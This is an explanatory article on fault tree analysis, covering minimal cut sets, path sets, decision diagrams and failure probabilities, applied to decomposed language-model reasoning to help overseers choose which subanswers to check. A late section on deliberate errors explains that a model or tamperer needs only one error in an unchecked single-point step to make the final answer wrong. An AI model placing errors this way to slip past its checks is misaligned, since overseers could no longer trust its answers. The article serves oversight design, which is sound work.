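# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and which errors are fatal in a reasoning decomposition tree

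## What a fault tree is, and how a tree of reasoning can be read as one

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller failures produce one unwanted outcome in a system. Engineers draw fault trees for aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants. They put the unwanted outcome at the top and work backwards, step by step, to the failures that could cause it.

The same diagram can describe reasoning in which a person or a language model splits a question into smaller ones, answers those, and builds the final answer from the results. The unwanted outcome is then a wrong final answer, and the smaller failures are wrong subanswers. Some wrong subanswers make the final answer wrong on their own, some do so only when combined with a second error, and some never do.

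### Events and gates

The outcome under study is the *top event*. At the bottom of the tree stand the *basic events*, failures that the analyst does not break down any further, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who presses the wrong switch. Between top and bottom sit *gates*. A gate takes several failures as inputs and has one failure as its output. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, define the usual ones:

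- An OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails.
- An AND gate fails only if all of its inputs fail.
- A voting gate, k out of n, fails if at least k of its n inputs fail.

The other two gates are special cases of the voting gate, since an OR gate is 1 out of n and an AND gate is n out of n.

Their example is a computer with one bus (the shared line that connects the parts), two processors, three memory units and one power supply. If the bus fails, the computer fails, so the bus feeds an OR gate near the top. Either processor can do the work alone, so the two processor branches meet in an AND gate. The memory fails only if at least two of its three units fail, so the units feed a 2-out-of-3 gate. The power supply serves both processors, so its failure is a single event that appears on both branches. Because events can be shared in this way, a fault "tree" is strictly a directed acyclic graph,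 in which the arrows never form a loop but one event may feed several gates.

Together, the gates determine whether the top event occurs for each possible set of failed components. This rule is called the *structure function*. Its inputs and output are all yes or no, so a component that half works has to count as either working or failed. Ruijters and Stoelinga also point out that a tree with only these gates is *coherent*, meaning that if a set of failures brings the system down, adding more failures never brings it back up.

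Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) stress in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a fault tree models only the faults that contribute to one outcome, the top event, and not everything that can go wrong. They report that analysts surprisingly often define the top event incorrectly, and they advise writing down what counts as success first.

### Where the method came from

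Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the technique in 1962, and its first success was on the Minuteman intercontinental missile, according to Boeing's 1968 guide *Fault Tree for Safety*. Boeing then adapted the technique to aircraft.

Nuclear regulators took up fault trees next. Tom Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) how a 1975 study of the same name used them to estimate the odds of a reactor meltdown. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methodology but called some of its calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disavowed the executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had listed as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The NRC issued its own manual, *Fault Tree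 Handbook* by Roberts, Vesely and colleagues, in 1981.

NASA had a similar history. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and it was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this result discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

A fault tree can have a system's logic right even when its probabilities are little better than guesses. The Lewis committee drew this distinction, and it applies to reasoning as well. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the tree a qualitative model that can also be evaluated numerically. When the subanswers come from a language model, the qualitative part is probably more trustworthy than the numbers.

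### Decomposition trees

A *decomposition tree* has at its root a question too large to answer in one step. Someone splits it into subquestions, splits those again where necessary, answers the smallest ones, and combines the answers up the tree to answer the root question.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert picks useful subquestions, copies of the AI system in training answer them, and the expert uses their answers to decide on an answer to the original question. The system then learns from what the expert and the copies produced together. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a variant in which the model answers each subquestion in a new context, which makes it harder for the model to rely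 on stray information from the original question without saying so. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming guide from a research non-profit, teaches readers to write such recursive question-answering programs and to add checks on individual reasoning steps. In many of these systems, the model chooses its next subquestion only after seeing earlier answers, so the tree may not be complete until the run ends.

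People who supervise AI are interested in decomposition because a lot of AI work is too large to check whole. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs a yes or no for whether the company broke each law. The output is tiny, but someone verifying it directly might have to read all the records. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even if the overseer can't reproduce that system's reasoning.

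One proposed solution is to break a task into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, until a human can reliably oversee each one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this approach when considering how to check an AI's summary of a thousand people's opinions. The approach remains mostly a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

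Even when the splitting works, it leaves many small pieces. An overseer with time to check ten subanswers out of a thousand has to choose which ten. A fault tree can help with that choice because it shows where a single error is enough to make the final answer wrong.

### Why "both" becomes an OR gate

To turn a decomposition tree into a fault tree, the analyst replaces each combining step with a gate whose inputs are failures. If a parent answer needs both A and B to be right, the correct gate is OR, because the parent fails if either is wrong. It is easy to choose AND by mistake because of the word "both", but "not (A right and B right)" is equivalent to "A wrong or B wrong".

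Stamatelatos and colleagues give a hardware example with two pumps. The event "no adequate flow" gets an OR gate if the system needs both pumps, and an AND gate if either pump is sufficient. In a test Boeing offered, the analyst uses OR if the lower event would by itself cause the event above it. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the event above, and uses AND.

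Voting gates need the same translation. A parent that needs at least m good answers out of n fails once n − m + 1 of them are wrong. A majority vote over three needs two good answers, so it fails once 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 are wrong. The two numbers are equal in this case, but they can differ. A parent that needs four good answers out of five fails once two are wrong.

The shape of the decomposition tree does not determine which gate is right. Three subanswers under one parent might be three terms of a sum, in which case any wrong term spoils the total and the gate is OR. If they are instead three attempts at the same problem, the gate is AND only when one right attempt is enough. That requires a way to tell which attempt is right, such as a program that tests each proposed solution. Spare pumps need no such test, because water flows whichever pump is running. Where no test exists for the attempts,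 a majority vote is a common substitute, and the gate is 2 out of 3.

### A running example

One example is the question of how many days a town's reservoir will last without rain. The root answer is the stored water divided by daily demand, so it requires a demand figure (D) and a storage estimate.

Three routes produce the storage estimate. Route 1 multiplies the surface area by the average depth, route 2 reads the volume off a capacity table, and route 3 adds up the layers between depth contours. All three take their data from one survey report (S). A further step (V) compares the three results and passes on the majority value. The reasoning also produces a remark (N) about the year the town built the dam, which no other step uses.

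The top event is a wrong root answer, which here means that the number of days is off by more than a tenth. A subanswer counts as wrong if its error is large enough to cause that.

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise the analyst to "think small", which means listing only the immediate causes of an event before going deeper. The example assumes that the final division never goes wrong, so the immediate causes of a wrong number of days are a wrong demand figure and a wrong storage estimate. The storage estimate is wrong if the voting step makes an error on good inputs, or if at least two of its three inputs are wrong. An analyst who went straight from the estimate to the routes would miss V, the error in the voting step.

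A route can deliver a wrong value because of its own mistake or because the survey report is wrong. The handbook describes a similar case, in which a drawbridge rises at the wrong moment because its operator gave the command. The bridge worked correctly, and the fault was in the command. Likewise, a route that correctly uses a misprinted survey has made no mistake of its own. X1, X2 and X3 therefore stand only for the routes' own mistakes. The error in the survey report is a separate event, S, which appears on all three branches, as the power supply did on both processor branches of the computer.

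The whole fault tree then looks like this:

- Wrong number of days (top event): OR gate
  - D: the demand figure is wrong
  - Wrong storage estimate: OR gate
    - V: the voting step goes wrong
    - At least two routes deliver a wrong value: 2-out-of-3 voting gate
      - Route 1 delivers a wrong value: OR gate over S and X1
      - Route 2 delivers a wrong value: OR gate over S and X2
      - Route 3 delivers a wrong value: OR gate over S and X3

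Each letter is true when that component has gone wrong. Under the structure function, the top event occurs when D is true, V is true, or at least two of (S or X1), (S or X2) and (S or X3) are true.

The error probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Component | What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S | The survey report is wrong | 0.01 |
| D | The demand figure is wrong | 0.02 |
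| V | The voting step passes on a wrong value despite good inputs | 0.005 |
| X1, X2, X3 | A route makes a mistake of its own | 0.1 each |
| N | The side remark is wrong | 0.2 |

N is the most error-prone item in the table, but it is not in the fault tree because no gate takes it as an input. This depends on the choice of top event. If the top event were "the written answer contains a false sentence", a wrong date for the dam would be enough to cause it.

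The example simplifies real reasoning in two ways. First, when two routes are wrong, they may well give different values, so that no value has a majority. This is still a wrong estimate in the tree, because only one route gives the right value. Second, a coherent tree cannot represent errors that cancel. If the demand figure and the storage estimate were both a fifth too high, for example, the division would still give the right number of days. Stamatelatos and colleagues exclude the hardware equivalent under what they call the No Miracles Rule, by which an analyst may not count on one unexpected failure to block the effects of another.

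### A component's role and its effect in one run

If route 1 makes the only mistake in a run, the vote discards its value and the root answer is still right.

The mistake made no difference in that run, because the town gets the same number with or without it. A mistake on route 1 can still matter in other runs, because the outcome depends on route 1 when exactly one of the other two routes has gone wrong and the rest is in order. The structure determines this before any run takes place. Engineers record it as minimal cut sets, which are sets of failures that cause the top event but would not if any one failure were removed. The effect of an error in a particular run, however, depends on what else happened in that run.

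Research on AI systems has addressed both questions. *Sherlock* (2025) studied roles by injecting faults into each node of workflows planned by a language model, over more than 100 graphs and 15,000 execution traces. Faults in the last nodes damaged the end result most, followed by faults in the first nodes and then those in the middle. These results are averages over many runs, so they don't show whether a given fault in a given run did any harm. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines individual failed runs. It marks whether each deviation in a run's record was introduced, propagated, transformed or corrected, which shows which errors the agents recovered from.

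Mixing up the questions leads to bad decisions about what to check. An overseer who has seen the vote give the right answer despite ten mistakes by route 1 may conclude that route 1 needs no attention. An overseer who has seen only a failed run, in which routes 1 and 2 were both wrong, may conclude that a mistake by route 1 is enough to make the answer wrong.

The names for errors in a run are based on the ways an error can turn out to be harmless. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues explain that whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure, above all its redundancy, and on its behaviour, since the part that contains the error may never be needed, or something may remove the error first.

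A *fatal* error makes the root answer wrong. In the reservoir example, a wrong demand figure is always fatal. Mistakes in two routes during the same run are fatal together, though neither would be fatal alone.

A *recoverable* error would make the root answer wrong unless a later step repairs it. The reservoir tree has no such step. Adding one that compares the storage estimate with the dam's published capacity, and redoes the work if they disagree, could make a slip in the voting step recoverable. The slip would still be fatal if the check missed it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's errors on competition mathematics often arose early and were sometimes recoverable from the same intermediate state.

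An *inconsequential* error, such as a wrong date for the dam, does not affect the root answer. Such errors are apparently common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most errors in language models' reasoning traces have no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought.

A *masked* error is one that redundant answers outvote in this run but that would matter if another answer also failed. Route 1's lone mistake is masked. Like the wrong date for the dam, it has no effect on the number of days, so comparing only root answers would not distinguish the two errors. If route 2 also made a mistake, the two routes' mistakes together would be fatal, whereas no further error anywhere in the tree would make the date of the dam affect the number of days.

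## How to find the minimal cut sets

The six components in the reservoir's fault tree can be right or wrong in 64 combinations, and 60 of them give a wrong number of days. Most of those 60 include errors that don't affect the answer. For example, when the demand figure is wrong, the answer is wrong whether or not route 2 is also wrong. Removing every superfluous error leaves only six combinations, which are the tree's minimal cut sets.

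### Definitions

For any set C of components, the structure function φ(C) is 1 if the top event occurs when all the components in C have failed and all others work, and 0 otherwise. Ruijters and Stoelinga define φ gate by gate. Each basic event gets the value 1 if its component is in C and 0 otherwise, the gates pass these values upwards, and the value at the top of the tree is φ(C).

- A *cut set* is a set C for which φ(C) = 1.
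- A *minimal cut set* is a cut set that stops being one if it loses any of its members.
- A *path set* is a set of components that, as long as all of them are right, keeps the top event from occurring even if everything else has gone wrong.

Minimal cut sets in the same tree can differ in size. The survey error S is fatal by itself, so {S} is a minimal cut set. The mistakes on routes 1 and 2, {X1, X2}, also form one, because they are fatal together but neither is fatal alone. The number of members is the *order* of the set, so {S} has order one and {X1, X2} has order two.

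In a coherent tree, the top event occurs exactly when the errors in a run include every member of at least one minimal cut set. The minimal cut sets therefore determine φ completely, though this does not hold where errors can cancel. Two analysts can draw quite different trees and still agree on when the top event occurs, because the trees have the same minimal cut sets. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, by Andrews and Lunt, gives a tree in which the system fails if three conditions all hold: b fails, at least one of a, b and c fails, and either d fails or both a and c fail. The second condition is redundant because it holds whenever b fails. The minimal cut sets are {b, d} and {a, b, c}, the same as those of a much simpler tree in the tutorial.

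### The top-down method, line by line

The top-down method starts with a one-line list containing the top event. The analyst replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events are left. For an OR gate, the analyst makes a copy of the line for each input and puts that input in place of the gate, because any one input is enough. For an AND gate, the analyst writes all the inputs on the same line, because all of them have to occur.

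Each voting gate first has to become a combination of AND and OR gates. *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's software turns a 2-out-of-3 gate into an OR gate over three AND gates, one for each pair of inputs.

In the table below, R1 means that route 1 gives a wrong value, and likewise for R2 and R3. Each is an OR gate over the survey error S and the route's own mistake.

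| Step | What the analyst replaces | The list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | {wrong number of days} |
| 1 | The top OR gate | {D}, {wrong storage estimate} |
| 2 | The OR gate for the storage estimate | {D}, {V}, {at least two routes wrong} |
| 3 | The 2-out-of-3 gate | {D}, {V}, {R1, R2}, {R1, R3}, {R2, R3} |
| 4 | R1, R2 and R3 | {D}, {V}, {S, S}, {S, X2}, {X1, S}, {X1, X2}, {S, S}, {S, X3}, {X1, S}, {X1, X3}, {S, S}, {S, X3}, {X2, S}, {X2, X3} |
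| 5 | Nothing; the analyst deletes repeats and supersets | {S}, {D}, {V}, {X1, X2}, {X1, X3}, {X2, X3} |

Every one of the fourteen lines after step 4 is a cut set, but most are not minimal. Three of them read {S, S}, which is just {S}, so the analyst keeps only one copy. Six more contain S together with a route's mistake. Since S alone is enough, the analyst deletes these supersets of {S}, which leaves six cut sets.

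Engineers usually write the same steps as algebra, with + for OR and · for AND. For routes 1 and 2 the calculation is

(S + X1) · (S + X2) = S·S + S·X2 + X1·S + X1·X2 = S + X1·X2.

The first simplification, S·S = S, is the idempotent law. The second, which removes S·X2 and X1·S because they contain S, is the law of absorption. Without these simplifications, the list of cut sets would still be correct, but it would be hard to see which errors matter. An analyst can also apply both laws after every step to keep the list short throughout.

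### What the six sets mean

The survey, the demand figure and the voting step are *single-point failures*, meaning that an error in any one of them is fatal. The routes' own mistakes are fatal only when they occur in at least two routes. The side remark N is not in the tree, so it appears in no cut set.

Under some design rules, no single component failure may bring down the system. Roberts and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to having no minimal cut set of order one, so an engineer can check the rule against the list of minimal cut sets. The reservoir calculation breaks the rule because it has three minimal cut sets of order one.

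One of those three failures, V, exists only because of the redundancy. If the storage estimate came from route 1 alone, with no vote, the minimal cut sets would be {S}, {D} and {X1}. With two more routes and a vote, the routes' errors appear only in cut sets of two, but {V} replaces {X1}. This is an improvement as long as the voting step is more reliable than a route, although the number of single-point failures stays the same. Combining several answers always requires a step to do it, and an error in that step can spoil the result.

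The analyst can also update the list during a run. If a check shows that route 1 is wrong, X1 has occurred and drops out of every set that contains it. {X1, X2} becomes {X2} and {X1, X3} becomes {X3}, which makes {X2, X3} redundant. The remaining sets are {S}, {D}, {V}, {X2} and {X3}, so an error in either route 2 or route 3 is now a single-point failure. If the check shows instead that route 1 is right, both sets containing X1 disappear, leaving {S}, {D}, {V} and {X2, X3}. The standard way to do this in a fault-tree program is with a *house event*, which the analyst can set to true or false before the program solves the tree.

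A masked error therefore leaves less protection for the rest of the run. An overseer who learns of one should probably check the other two routes next, even though the answer so far is right.

### How a shared part defeats redundancy

The computer that Ruijters and Stoelinga use as their example seems to be well protected, since it has a spare processor and a spare memory unit. The top-down method gives these minimal cut sets:

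- the bus
- the power supply
- both processors
- any two of the three memory units, which makes three sets

(Their own tree adds the condition that the computer is in use, so each of their sets has one more member.)

Anyone would expect the bus, which sits right under the top OR gate. The power supply is less obvious, because it appears only below the AND gate that joins the two processor branches. An engineer who saw the AND gate might conclude that nothing beneath it could be fatal alone. Write P for the power supply, C1 and C2 for the processors and M for a memory failure. The AND gate then gives

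(C1 + P + M) · (C2 + P + M) = P + M + C1·C2.

P is on both sides, so it remains as a cut set by itself. The same is true of the survey report in the reservoir example. If the survey is wrong, all three routes use the same wrong data, and the vote has no correct majority to pass on.

The algebra works only if the analyst gives the shared part a single name. Suppose someone draws the survey error as three separate events, S1, S2 and S3, one for each route. Each pair of routes then yields four pairs of errors, such as {S1, S2} and {S1, X2}, and {S} is no longer on the list. The list now has two single-point failures and twelve pairs, which looks safer than the correct list. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because if three calls each receive a copy of the same document, the log shows three inputs and the analyst has to recognise them as one. The method also misses any shared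 cause that nobody has drawn.

A second survey doesn't necessarily help. Suppose routes 1 and 2 keep the old report and route 3 gets a new one. An error in the old report still spoils two of the three routes, enough to outvote the third, so {S} stays on the list. With only two surveys, one must serve at least two routes. Each route needs its own survey to remove the single-point failure. The twelve pairs would then be correct.

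Roberts and colleagues describe a similar case in which the shared part is easy to overlook. A pump fills a tank. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and a timer stops it after 60 seconds in case the switch sticks. The top event is a burst tank. Both safeguards open the same relay, so if that relay jams shut, neither can stop the pump. The minimal cut sets are the relay alone, a tank defect alone, and three pairs that each combine the pressure switch with another electrical part.

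When this system was used as a classroom exercise, the most frequent mistake reported was to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch, which leaves the relay out of the tree. No algorithm can recover a single-point failure that the tree omits. In a reasoning tree, the steps most likely to be left out are probably the dull ones, like copying a number from one subanswer into the next.

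### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated. The aircraft had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure it. The left sensor read about 21 degrees off, and the flight recorder shows the two sensors disagreeing by that amount until the end of the recording.

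MCAS nevertheless activated repeatedly. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the investigation's finding that MCAS "was designed to rely on a single AOA (Angle of Attack) sensor". The aircraft had a second, good reading, but MCAS did not use it, so the sensor fault was a minimal cut set of order one for the top event "MCAS wrongly pushes the nose down". KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that a single faulty sensor also triggered MCAS in the second MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019.

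The sensor was not a single-point failure for the loss of the aircraft, however. The same plane had flown to Jakarta the night before with the same bad sensor. MCAS activated repeatedly on that flight too, but the crew stopped it by switching off the stabiliser's electric trim, and they landed. With "loss of the aircraft" as the top event, the sensor fault must therefore be combined with at least one other event, the crew not cutting off the trim in time. The two events were hardly independent, because the bad reading also produced a stall warning and disagreeing speed and altitude displays, and KNKT found that the multiple alerts contributed to the second crew's difficulties. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS.

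KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University reports that a factor counted if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Membership of a minimal cut set requires more, because the rest of the set does not cause the top event if any member is absent.

Before letting the aircraft fly again, the US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to take data from two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). If the function acts only when both sensors agree, it takes two bad readings to activate it wrongly. But then the failure of either sensor can stop the function from working when the pilots need it. That is a different top event with its own fault tree, in which each sensor is a single-point failure.

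### The bottom-up method and path sets

An analyst can also do the substitutions from the bottom of the tree upwards. In the reservoir example, route 1 delivers a wrong value if S or X1 occurs, route 2 if S or X2 occurs, and route 3 if S or X3 occurs. The voting gate then has the minimal cut sets {S}, {X1, X2}, {X1, X3} and {X2, X3}. The storage estimate adds {V}, and the top event adds {D}.

The final list is the same, but this method also gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event. Anyone who reuses the storage estimate to answer a different question will already have its five sets. However, Ruijters and Stoelinga note that the bottom-up method usually produces longer intermediate results, because it offers fewer chances to simplify along the way.

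Path sets describe the same tree by what must go right. The number of days is right exactly when every minimal cut set contains at least one component that is right. The survey, the demand figure and the voting step must therefore all be right, since each is a single-point failure, and at least two routes must have made no mistake of their own, since the other three cut sets are pairs of routes. This gives three minimal path sets, each made up of S, D, V and two of the routes.

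An overseer can stop checking once they have confirmed everything in one path set. Someone who has confirmed the survey, the demand figure, the voting step and the work on routes 1 and 2 knows that the number of days is right without opening route 3. The path sets also show how much checking a structure needs. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ten minimal cut sets of order one and a single path set of order ten, so the overseer has to check every step. If there are ten attempts at a problem and one right attempt is enough, there is a single minimal cut set of order ten and there are ten path sets of order one, so the overseer only has to confirm one attempt.

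Any program that finds minimal cut sets can find minimal path sets too. The analyst gives it the *dual* tree, which has AND gates in place of OR gates, OR gates in place of AND gates, and "is right" in place of "is wrong" at every basic event. A k-out-of-n gate becomes an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n gate, by the same conversion that turns a number of right answers needed into a number of wrong ones. (Ruijters and Stoelinga print n − k here, which must be a slip, since the dual of an OR gate has to be an AND gate.)

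### Binary decision diagrams

Modern programs often avoid substitution and convert the fault tree into a *binary decision diagram* instead. This is a chart of yes-or-no questions, one component at a time, that ends at 1 if the top event occurs and at 0 if it does not. The reservoir tree needs seven questions if the order is S, D, V, X1, X2, X3:

| Question | If wrong | If right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (S) | 1 | Ask about D |
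| Demand figure (D) | 1 | Ask about V |
| Voting step (V) | 1 | Ask about X1 |
| Route 1 (X1) | Ask about X2, first version | Ask about X2, second version |
| Route 2 (X2), first version: route 1 was wrong | 1 | Ask about X3 |
| Route 2 (X2), second version: route 1 was right | Ask about X3 | 0 |
| Route 3 (X3) | 1 | 0 |

The saving comes from the last row. When the question about route 3 comes up, exactly one of the other routes contains a mistake. It doesn't matter which, so one question covers both cases.

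To read off cut sets, the analyst follows each path that ends at 1 and notes which components were wrong along it. This diagram has six such paths, and they give exactly the six minimal cut sets, but that match depends partly on the order of the questions. If the questions about the routes come first, there are still seven questions, but one path runs through "route 1 wrong, route 2 right, route 3 right, survey wrong". It gives {X1, S}, a cut set that isn't minimal. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) explain in *BDDs Strike Back* that programs deal with this by building a second diagram, which excludes from each "wrong" branch whatever the matching "right" branch already covers.

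The order of the questions can also change the size of the diagram. Ruijters and Stoelinga show a tree with four basic events whose diagram has 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another. Even deciding whether a given order is the best one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Programs therefore choose the order by rules of thumb, which work well enough for the trees engineers build. Basgöze and colleagues tested their program on 215 ordinary fault trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events.

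### When there are too many cut sets

A compact diagram can have an enormous number of minimal cut sets. For example, majority votes in which each answer can go wrong in only one way have the following counts.

| Answers in the vote | Wrong answers that defeat it | Minimal cut sets | Questions in the decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 126 | 25 |
| 21 | 11 | 352,716 | 121 |

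The decision diagram stays small because it only tracks the number of wrong answers, while the list of minimal cut sets must include every possible group of eleven wrong answers. The software that Russell and colleagues describe accepts voting gates with at most nine inputs, so it never lists more than 126 groups for one gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a neater solution, treating "any 11 of these 21" as a single unexpanded term.

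The number of minimal cut sets can also grow exponentially without voting gates. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a problem, each attempt has two steps that must both be right, and one right attempt is enough. The system fails only if at least one step goes wrong in every attempt. Each minimal cut set therefore contains one of the two steps from each attempt, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. With thirty attempts there are more than a billion, from only sixty basic events. Ruijters and Stoelinga therefore reject a published claim that an algorithm finds all minimal cut sets in time proportional to the number of basic events, because just listing the sets can take exponentially longer.

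Solving separate parts of the tree on their own makes the work easier. Russell and colleagues' program finds subtrees in which each basic event is an input to only one gate, treats each such subtree as a single event, and expands it only at the end. The storage estimate in the reservoir example cannot be treated this way, because the survey error is an input to three gates, one for each route.

The other common remedy is to stop at a certain order. Roberts and colleagues describe it as normal practice to compute only the sets with one, two or perhaps three members. The program can drop a line as soon as it contains too many basic events, since further substitution never removes any. The resulting list omits the larger sets but is otherwise correct, because an omitted set is larger than every set on the list and so could not have made any of them redundant.

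A cut-off can leave some components out of the list entirely. If an analyst stopped at order one in the reservoir example, the list would be {S}, {D} and {V}. The three routes would be missing, just like the remark about the year of the dam, and a reader might conclude that mistakes on the routes don't matter. In the vote over 21 answers, a cut-off at order ten would remove all 352,716 sets.

The justification for a cut-off is that many independent failures rarely coincide. This could mislead in an example from Roberts and colleagues, where a minimal cut set of order four includes three timers. If the timers are identical, a single cause might disable all three, and the set would then behave like one of order two. Roberts and colleagues therefore suggest computing selected larger sets where a common cause is possible.

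### Random and deliberate errors

None of these methods uses probabilities, except when a program drops unlikely sets. The six minimal cut sets of the reservoir tree would be the same however likely the survey was to be wrong, and even if somebody had falsified it.

*Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT* (Barrère and Hankin, 2020) includes both ordinary failures and attacks in one fault tree. The tree describes a fire protection system that can start its sprinklers automatically or by remote control. Either an ordinary communications failure or a cyber attack can disable the remote channel. One of the minimal cut sets pairs a failure of the automatic trigger with the attack, which the tree includes as a basic event like any other.

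This matters for language models because an overseer may not know whether a wrong subanswer is an honest mistake. If a model, or someone who has tampered with its sources, wanted to make the number of days wrong, one error in the survey, the demand figure or the voting step would be enough. If the overseer had checked all three, the adversary would need an error in each of any two routes. In general, the number of errors an adversary needs is the order of the smallest minimal cut set in which nothing has been checked.

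Ignoring cut sets above a low order is much harder to defend in this setting, where someone may place errors deliberately. Three independent mistakes may almost never coincide, but someone who can place one error can perhaps place three, and would choose three that form a cut set.

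## How likely failure is, and which component matters most

An error in the survey, the demand figure or the voting step is fatal, so the list of minimal cut sets includes all three without ranking them. But the demand figure is four times as likely to be wrong as the voting step. The analyst has to put probabilities into the tree to show that difference, and to work out whether three rare single-point failures matter more than three routes that each go wrong one time in ten.

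### Probabilities at the gates

Suppose that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes no other error more or less likely. If the inputs to a gate are wrong with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Ruijters and Stoelinga give these formulas for the output:

- AND gate: p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ
- OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ), which is one minus the chance that every input is right
- Voting gate, k out of n: p₁ · P(at least k − 1 of the others are wrong) + (1 − p₁) · P(at least k of the others are wrong)

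The analyst applies the last formula repeatedly until the remaining terms are simple. The preprint of the survey contains errors here. With 1 standing for failure, it gives the output of an AND gate as the maximum of the inputs and the output of an OR gate as the minimum, which is the wrong way round. Its voting formula also needs a different starting value, since the probability that at least zero inputs fail is always 1.

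In the reservoir example, the voting formula gives the chance that at least two routes make a mistake of their own:

0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028

Here 0.19 is the chance that at least one of routes 2 and 3 is wrong, and 0.01 is the chance that both are. So if each of the three routes is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, leaving the survey aside.

The survey feeds all three routes, so it can't just be added at the bottom of the tree. The gate formulas require independent inputs, and two branches that share an event are not independent even if all the basic events are. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an extreme example, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event with probability 0.1. The gate fails whenever the event occurs, so it fails with probability 0.1, but multiplying the input probabilities gives 0.01. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the rule that always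 holds, P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A). When A and B are the same event, P(B given A) is 1.

An analyst who ignored this in the reservoir tree would calculate that each route delivers a wrong value with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109, and that at least two do so with probability 0.033, when the true figure is 0.038. The gap is fairly small here, but it grows as the routes become more reliable. If each route made its own mistake once in a thousand runs, the same calculation would give 0.00036. The true figure could not be below 0.01, because the survey is wrong that often, so the result would be too small by a factor of almost 28.

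The remedy is to deal with the shared event first. If the survey is wrong (probability 0.01), the number of days is certainly wrong. If the survey is right (probability 0.99), it drops out of the tree, and the demand figure, the voting step and the three routes have nothing left in common. The OR formula then gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.972 = 0.0522. Putting the two cases together:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0522 = 0.0617

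A binary decision diagram does this splitting for every component. Each run follows exactly one path through the diagram's questions, so the analyst can add the path probabilities without counting any run twice.

| Path to a wrong number of days | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survey wrong | 0.01000 |
| Survey right, demand figure wrong | 0.01980 |
| Survey and demand figure right, voting step wrong | 0.00485 |
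| Those three right, routes 1 and 2 wrong | 0.00965 |
| Those three right, routes 1 and 3 wrong, route 2 right | 0.00869 |
| Those three right, routes 2 and 3 wrong, route 1 right | 0.00869 |
| Total | 0.06168 |

The root answer is therefore wrong in about one run in sixteen.

### What goes wrong when the analyst adds up the cut sets

A quicker method, called the *rare-event approximation*, is to multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add the products. Much fault-tree software uses it by default. For the reservoir it gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.005 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.065, a little above the exact 0.0617.

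The sum is too high because it counts some runs more than once. If all three routes are wrong, for example, all three pairs of routes have failed, and the run counts three times. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting, for every pair of cut sets, the probability that both fail. In the reservoir tree, this subtracts 0.0044 and leaves 0.0606, which is slightly too low. The analyst then adds back the probability that all three cut sets in each triple fail, and so on. Andrews and Lunt point out that the full correction quickly becomes impractical. A tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets has about 5 billion pairs and 170 trillion triples.

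A compromise that needs less computation is to treat the cut sets as independent and apply the OR formula to them. This *minimal cut set upper bound* is 0.0633 for the reservoir. In a coherent tree with independent errors, it is never below the true value. It also never exceeds 1, though Russell and colleagues warn that the plain sum can.

Ruijters and Stoelinga show that the sum can be far off. If ten minimal cut sets share no events and each has probability 0.1, the sum is 1, which would mean certain failure. The true probability of failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so the system works about one time in three.

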